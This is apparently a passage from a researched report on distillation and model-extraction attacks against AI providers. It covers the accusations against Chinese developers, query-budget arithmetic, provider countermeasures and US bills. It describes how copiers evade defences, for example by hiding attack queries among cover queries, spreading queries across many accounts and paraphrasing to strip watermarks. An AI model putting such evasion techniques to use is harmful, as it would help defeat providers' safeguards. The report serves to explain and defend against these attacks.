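Even a tenfold error would leave these sums small for a company that trains large models. If programmers earning $40 an hour wrote the answers instead, at half an hour each, 16 million answers would cost $320 million, or 400 times as much. Free labels saved an attacker little on everyday photographs, which people can label in seconds, but they save a great deal when each label is a worked solution to a hard problem.

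Besides American models and human writers, a copier can get worked solutions from open models such as R1, whose weights have been public since January 2025. The newest commercial model therefore helps the copier only to the extent that its answers are better than those of the best free model.

### Replies and competing interests

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US advisory on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back its AI industry.

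Moonshot had already denied in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, which it credited to original changes in the model's architecture. DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, though some of the web pages it had collected contained them. That explanation covers the base model but not the exchanges that Anthropic counted in 2026.

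Distillation has legitimate uses, and Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which appears in The Straits Times, and notes that the practice is not illegal and is common elsewhere. The objection is to distilling another developer's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

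Chinese researchers often disclosed their sources. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. Tom's Hardware cites a report that an American company, Thinking Machines, also used outputs from models including Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

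The accusers have a stake in the matter. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, which threatens the business of companies that sell access to theirs. In its February post, Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported and that would hinder its competitors. Only Anthropic and those it shares the data with can see the accounts and requests on which it based its attributions. None of this shows that the counts are wrong, and Anthropic reported that partners had seen some of the same activity.

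The complaint also sounds odd to people whose work the American companies used. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces twelve copyright cases in New York. Anthropic had argued in 2023 that training on copyrighted works was fair use because it analyses statistical relationships between words. A distiller could make much the same argument about training on Claude's answers. The distillers differ in that they allegedly used fraudulent accounts and aimed to build a direct competitor, but authors also say that the models compete with them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond when Computer Weekly asked how their own practices differed.

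### How much the copying contributed

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them gave a measurement of how much distillation contributed. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the developers could do at full scale.

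If each exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3's main training. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 2%. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to pass R1's reasoning to its small models. On this rough estimate, copied answers cannot replace a large model's main training, but they could supply most of the refinement that follows.

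In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to affect updates to existing models soon, while limits on computing power would constrain the large training runs behind new flagship models. Copying therefore depends heavily on the copier's own model, since a company that can't train a strong base model has little for the copied answers to improve.

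Events in November gave some indirect evidence that training on another model's answers helps. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, also a Reuters report, cites a person who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Another person said that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had turned to learning from Google's and Meta's models. But both sources were anonymous, and new American limits on overseas computing power threatened the same companies at the same time. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that week and claimed that a new design let it match models three to four times its size.

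OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The number of accounts is a sign of how much some developers still want its models' answers, but it doesn't show how much their own models improve from training on them.

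## How many queries attackers get, and what providers can do

The campaigns against Claude involved millions of exchanges, but most organisations that use machine learning don't run public services of that size. From April to July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with one of their projects (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023).

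Outsiders could query the model and read its outputs in 32.8% of cases, and had no access to the model, its data or its outputs in 25.1%. Another quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the questions. Among those who answered them all, the two shares were about 44% and 34%.

The table compares the number of queries outsiders could send with the number that 40 papers on model extraction required.

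| Queries | Respondents | Extraction papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Twenty-five of the 40 papers needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. Those attacks also work where there is no limit. An attack that needs more than 100,000 queries could run against at most 17% of the projects, while one that needs a few dozen could run against up to 44%.

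A few dozen queries can be enough to copy a simple model. Equation solving recovers a two-class logistic regression with 60 features from 61 scores. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 27% of respondents used inputs with only 10 to 100 features. The survey doesn't show how many projects were exposed to this attack, because the researchers dropped a planned question about whether services return scores.

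The sample leans towards Europe and North America, and the answers are self-reported. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6%, but they recruited through personal contacts and online communities, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Each project counts once, regardless of how many users it has, so the survey describes typical projects better than it describes the large public services that attract organised copying.

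For those services, the newer evidence comes from providers' reports. Anthropic first counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. The attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning averaged four requests per user. A strict limit on each account can therefore still allow a very large total across many accounts.

Providers have many possible countermeasures but have not agreed on which to use. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) found no consensus on a standard defence against model stealing, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still describes the field as fragmented.

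### Returning less

If a provider removes confidence scores from its outputs, copying a small model takes 20 to 100 times as many queries, but training a copy of a larger model is hardly any harder. Removing scores also hurts honest customers, who may, for example, use them to pick out uncertain cases for a person to check.

A provider that returns only the top few scores still reveals limits on the scores it hides. Suppose a language model returns five token probabilities that add up to 0.96, the smallest of which is 0.02. The hidden probabilities must then add up to 0.04, and none can be larger than 0.02. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) studies what such truncated answers reveal, and notes that reasoning can be copied from text alone.

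Hiding the model's written reasoning removes more of what a copier wants. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also stopped customers from modifying the conversation history, to make reasoning harder to extract. That would inconvenience developers who edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long exchange.

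### Altering the answers

As the test with flipped labels showed, random errors in the answers can hurt honest customers more than attackers, because an attacker can repeat a question. If a service flips one label in five, a customer who asks once is wrong 20% of the time, while an attacker who asks nine times and takes the majority answer is wrong about 2% of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that such noise multiplies the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor for an attacker who can choose any input.

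If a provider gives the same wrong answer every time a query is repeated, attackers can't remove the error by repeating the query, but the answer still misleads honest customers. *Model Privacy* (2025) analyses this conflict between usefulness and protection mathematically.

Some defences therefore alter only the answers to unusual inputs. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes one by Kariyappa and Qureshi, which returns incorrect predictions for inputs unlike the training data and correct ones for the rest. Shafran and colleagues' altered model also made unrelated queries less useful, but it was somewhat less accurate. These methods work best against attackers who send random noise or unrelated photographs. An attacker whose inputs resemble the training data still gets correct answers. These defences may also give a wrong answer to a customer who submits a genuine but unusual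 photograph.

### Making text harder to learn from

Language-model providers face a harder version of this problem, because the text that customers pay for is also the training material. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the aim as two conditions. Let $A$ be accuracy on a set of questions, $S$ a student trained on the original text, $S_R$ one trained on rewritten text, $T$ the teacher and $T_R$ the teacher with its text rewritten. The provider wants

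$$A(S) - A(S_R) > \delta, \qquad A(T) - A(T_R) \le \epsilon$$

with $\delta$ large and $\epsilon$ small. The student should lose a lot of accuracy and the teacher almost none.

The second condition doesn't account for customers who read the reasoning to check an answer. They need it to be clear even if the answer is right. Whether the first condition holds depends on the student model. A provider can test a few students, but the copier chooses which model to train and can clean the text beforehand.

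*DistillGuard* (2026) tests a simple defence, paraphrasing each answer with a second model at three different strengths, so that the student can't learn the teacher's exact phrasing habits. This may not protect reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues found that students learn reasoning mostly from how the steps are organised, and a faithful paraphrase keeps the steps in order.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a defence that corrupts the style of a model's answers. It draws on a 2025 finding by Lippmann and Yang that much of the improvement in distilled reasoning models comes from imitating style. The paper acknowledges that any defence that changes the final text risks making conversation less natural. An attacker might also undo the change by having another model rewrite all the answers in one style.

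Where a service returns scores, it can transform those. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) measures what a student could learn from them as

$$I(Z;\,X \mid Y)$$

One paper proposes reducing the information that the logits $Z$ contain about the input $X$ once the correct label $Y$ is known. If every picture of a cat received identical scores, this quantity would be zero for cats, and a model trained to copy the scores could no longer learn which cats look like foxes. The paper reports that the method makes distillation much less effective while preserving task accuracy. It doesn't apply to services that return only text, because they don't expose logits.

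In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. This leaves most customers unaffected, but any whom the provider wrongly suspects get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also report that the accused companies try to detect such countermeasures by evaluating the quality of the answers they collect.

### Charging money or computation

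Higher prices deter attacks that need many queries. At a tenth of a cent per query, the data-free attack DFME, which uses 20 million queries, would cost $20,000, over eight times the price of human labels for the same dataset. But the semi-supervised attack with 250 queries would cost only 25 cents, and honest customers would also pay the higher price on every query.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes keeping answers accurate but making the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each one. A puzzle of fixed difficulty would do little to deter attackers. If it took one second on a processor that rents for 5 cents an hour, 20 million queries would cost the attacker about $280 extra.

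The paper's defence therefore makes the puzzle harder as an account appears to extract more information. It estimates how much each query reveals with PATE, a privacy method that uses several models trained on separate parts of the data. A query counts as revealing more when these models disagree on the answer. Ordinary customers should mostly get easy puzzles, but even a short delay can matter, since 35.8% of the respondents in the 2023 survey needed results in real time. The defence keeps a separate estimate for each account, so an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts gets easier puzzles.

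### Limiting and verifying accounts

Suppose a provider allows each account $L$ queries a day. An attacker who wants $Q$ queries within $T$ days then needs

$$\frac{Q}{L\,T}$$

accounts. At 1,000 queries a day, 20 million queries take 20,000 account-days, which is 55 years for one account or 20 days for 1,000 accounts. With the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic counted, they would take less than a day.

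The next table applies the same limit to other attacks.

| Attack | Queries | One account | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 copy, semi-supervised | 250 | under a day | under a day |
| Sentiment copy from Wikipedia text | 67,349 | 67 days | under a day |
| Copy from unrelated photographs | 3.4 million | 9 years | 3.4 days |
| Data-free copy (DFME) | 20 million | 55 years | 20 days |
| Parameters of a small network, labels only | 5.3 billion | 14,500 years | 15 years |

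A limit of 1,000 queries a day stops the attacks at the bottom of the table but not the one at the top. It also does little against attacks on single inputs, such as a 328-query search for one adversarial example or a one-query membership test. Under this limit, a business that needs to classify a million photographs a day could not use the service unless the provider made an exception.

Verifying customers makes each additional account more expensive. If a verified account cost an attacker $10, the 1,000 accounts for a 20-day attack would cost $10,000, five times the price of the queries at Amazon's 2016 rate. Identity checks also deter honest customers, especially those who only want to try the service. Providers still need to monitor usage, because customers can share or resell access. The agencies advise providers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription suggests,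 new accounts that immediately reach their maximum, and individual customers with the traffic of a large company.

### Watching for suspicious patterns

Providers can also examine the queries themselves. Thesia and Suthar describe PRADA, a detector that measures the distances between a customer's queries and flags a sequence when those distances don't follow the expected bell curve. Generated noise tends to fail this test, but their own attack passes because it uses Stable Diffusion to make every query look like a natural picture.

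They propose looking at the order of the queries instead. Let $h_t$ be the target's internal features for query $t$, and $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ the change from one query to the next. The detector averages the cosine

$$\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}$$

over recent queries. A positive average means that the queries keep moving in one direction, as they do when an attacker gradually improves them. A second check flags inputs on which the main model disagrees with several smaller ones. Thesia and Suthar report that the two checks cut their attack's success rate to 21.6%.

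They expect an average near zero from honest customers, assuming these customers send unrelated inputs. For independent inputs, the average would be about −0.5, because $h_t$ appears with a plus sign in one change and a minus sign in the next. That should make an attack easier to distinguish from unrelated queries, but some honest customers send related ones. For example, successive frames from a moving camera might also drift in one direction.

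An attacker can also hide a pattern among ordinary queries. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) tested a detector that uses a customer's query history to protect decision trees. The detector blocked the standard attack at the very beginning. The paper then tested it against an attacker who sent up to 40 harmless "cover" queries for each real one, and concluded that the detector was useful but only a first step. Forty cover queries per real one make an attack 41 times as long. Attacking BigML's credit tree would take about 47,000 queries instead of 1,150, which would still cost under $5 at Amazon's old price, while DFME would take 820 million queries.

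False alarms are another drawback of detection. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, and a detector catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. It flags about 10,000 honest customers, or more than 100 for each attacker it catches. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. derive upper limits on how often a broad class of detectors can catch searches for adversarial examples at a given rate of false alarms.

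Cryptography suggests a more basic limit. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies learners who query through an intermediary they don't trust. The learner uses a secret to choose queries so that the answers are informative to the learner, but an observer without the secret learns nothing useful. Canetti and Karchmer note that this exposes limitations in current defences against model extraction.

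Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, applies the idea to providers that decide whether to answer by examining queries. If no efficient test can tell the attacker's queries from honest ones, then for any efficient detector

$$\Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{attacker}] \approx \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{honest customer}]$$

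Some attacks leave a detector with two options: let the attacker through, or block honest customers about as often as it blocks the attacker. Karchmer proves that such attacks exist for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, assuming that learning parity with noise, a standard cryptographic problem, is sufficiently hard.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but detectors can still be useful. Published attacks were mostly designed to save queries, and many leave obvious patterns. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that use other information, such as a customer's identity or payment details, or defences that change the answers or the price.

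### Proving that a model is a copy

A provider that fails to prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. One way is to watermark the target by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. If a rival's model gives the same answers, it probably learned them from the target. But the copy may not learn those answers if the copier never sends the secret inputs, and Thesia and Suthar note that extraction can remove fragile watermarks. More robust designs tie the secret behaviour to the model's main task.

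Text watermarks are detected statistically. For example, a provider can secretly split the vocabulary in half and make its model slightly prefer words from one half. Unrelated text should draw about 50% of its words from that half. If a suspect model draws 52% of 10,000 independently chosen words from it, the excess is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites 2024 work showing that a student fine-tuned on watermarked text keeps a detectable trace, even if only a small part of its training data was marked.

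Watermarking slightly changes the wording that honest customers get, and a copier can weaken the trace by paraphrasing. A watermark also can't show how the copier obtained the text. DeepSeek said that some web pages it had collected contained OpenAI outputs. If those outputs had been watermarked, they could have left the same trace in DeepSeek's model without any queries to OpenAI.

*Dataset Inference* (2021) requires no watermark and leaves the service's answers unchanged. It reverses the roles in membership inference by having the owner test a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data. Each record provides only weak evidence, but the owner can combine evidence from the whole dataset. If training records lie on average only 0.05 standard deviations further from the suspect's decision boundary than comparable new records, then with 10,000 of each, the difference is 3.5 times its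 standard error.

However, *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and Liu, 2022) shows that dataset inference can wrongly identify an independent model as stolen when its developer used different records from the same distribution. An honest rival in the same business may well have such data. The paper also shows that a thief can escape detection by training the copy on adversarial examples, though this makes the copy somewhat less accurate.

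### Terms of use and new bills

If a provider's terms forbid training competing models on its outputs, the provider can close the account of a customer who breaks them or sue the customer for breach of contract. But distillation itself is not illegal, and a contract generally doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it.

Other existing laws fit the problem poorly. According to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, people abroad are hard to prosecute under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and trade secret claims are difficult because particular outputs are hard to link to a competitor's abilities. US trade secret law also doesn't treat reverse engineering as improper in itself, so an owner would probably have to show that the copier used deception or broke an obligation.

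In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives, one of several remedies members of Congress proposed that year. According to LegisLetter, the bill targets foreign actors who bypass the owner's access controls and query a closed American model to replicate it or train a competitor. The government would publish a list of attackers. Those named could face blocking sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill.

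The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Huxiu reported in July that the full House had passed it. It had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), was still urging the government to pass it.

It is hard to penalise copying without also penalising research. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate work. A June amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) describes training that complies with the owner's terms as a legitimate research method. This protects researchers who have permission, but it lets each company decide, through its terms, much of what counts as permitted research.

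The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) takes a similar approach. According to PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act*, the bill's main additions are a confidential channel for companies to share information with the Commerce Department, a public guide to detecting extraction, and penalties for those who supply fraudulent accounts. Some companies had already begun sharing information without a law. In April, The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information to detect distillation. Such sharing could reveal a campaign that looks small to each company alone.

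A third bill, introduced in October, would have the US standards institute NIST define "distillation attacks" and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). The government can already sanction foreign companies, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. CTB with Zhou Zhou reports that by mid-October the US had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation.

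The House and Senate bills focus on foreign copying of closed American models. Their main provisions would not cover an American company that copied a domestic rival's ultrasound classifier. The rival would still depend on its contract, trade secret law and any evidence it could gather from the copy.
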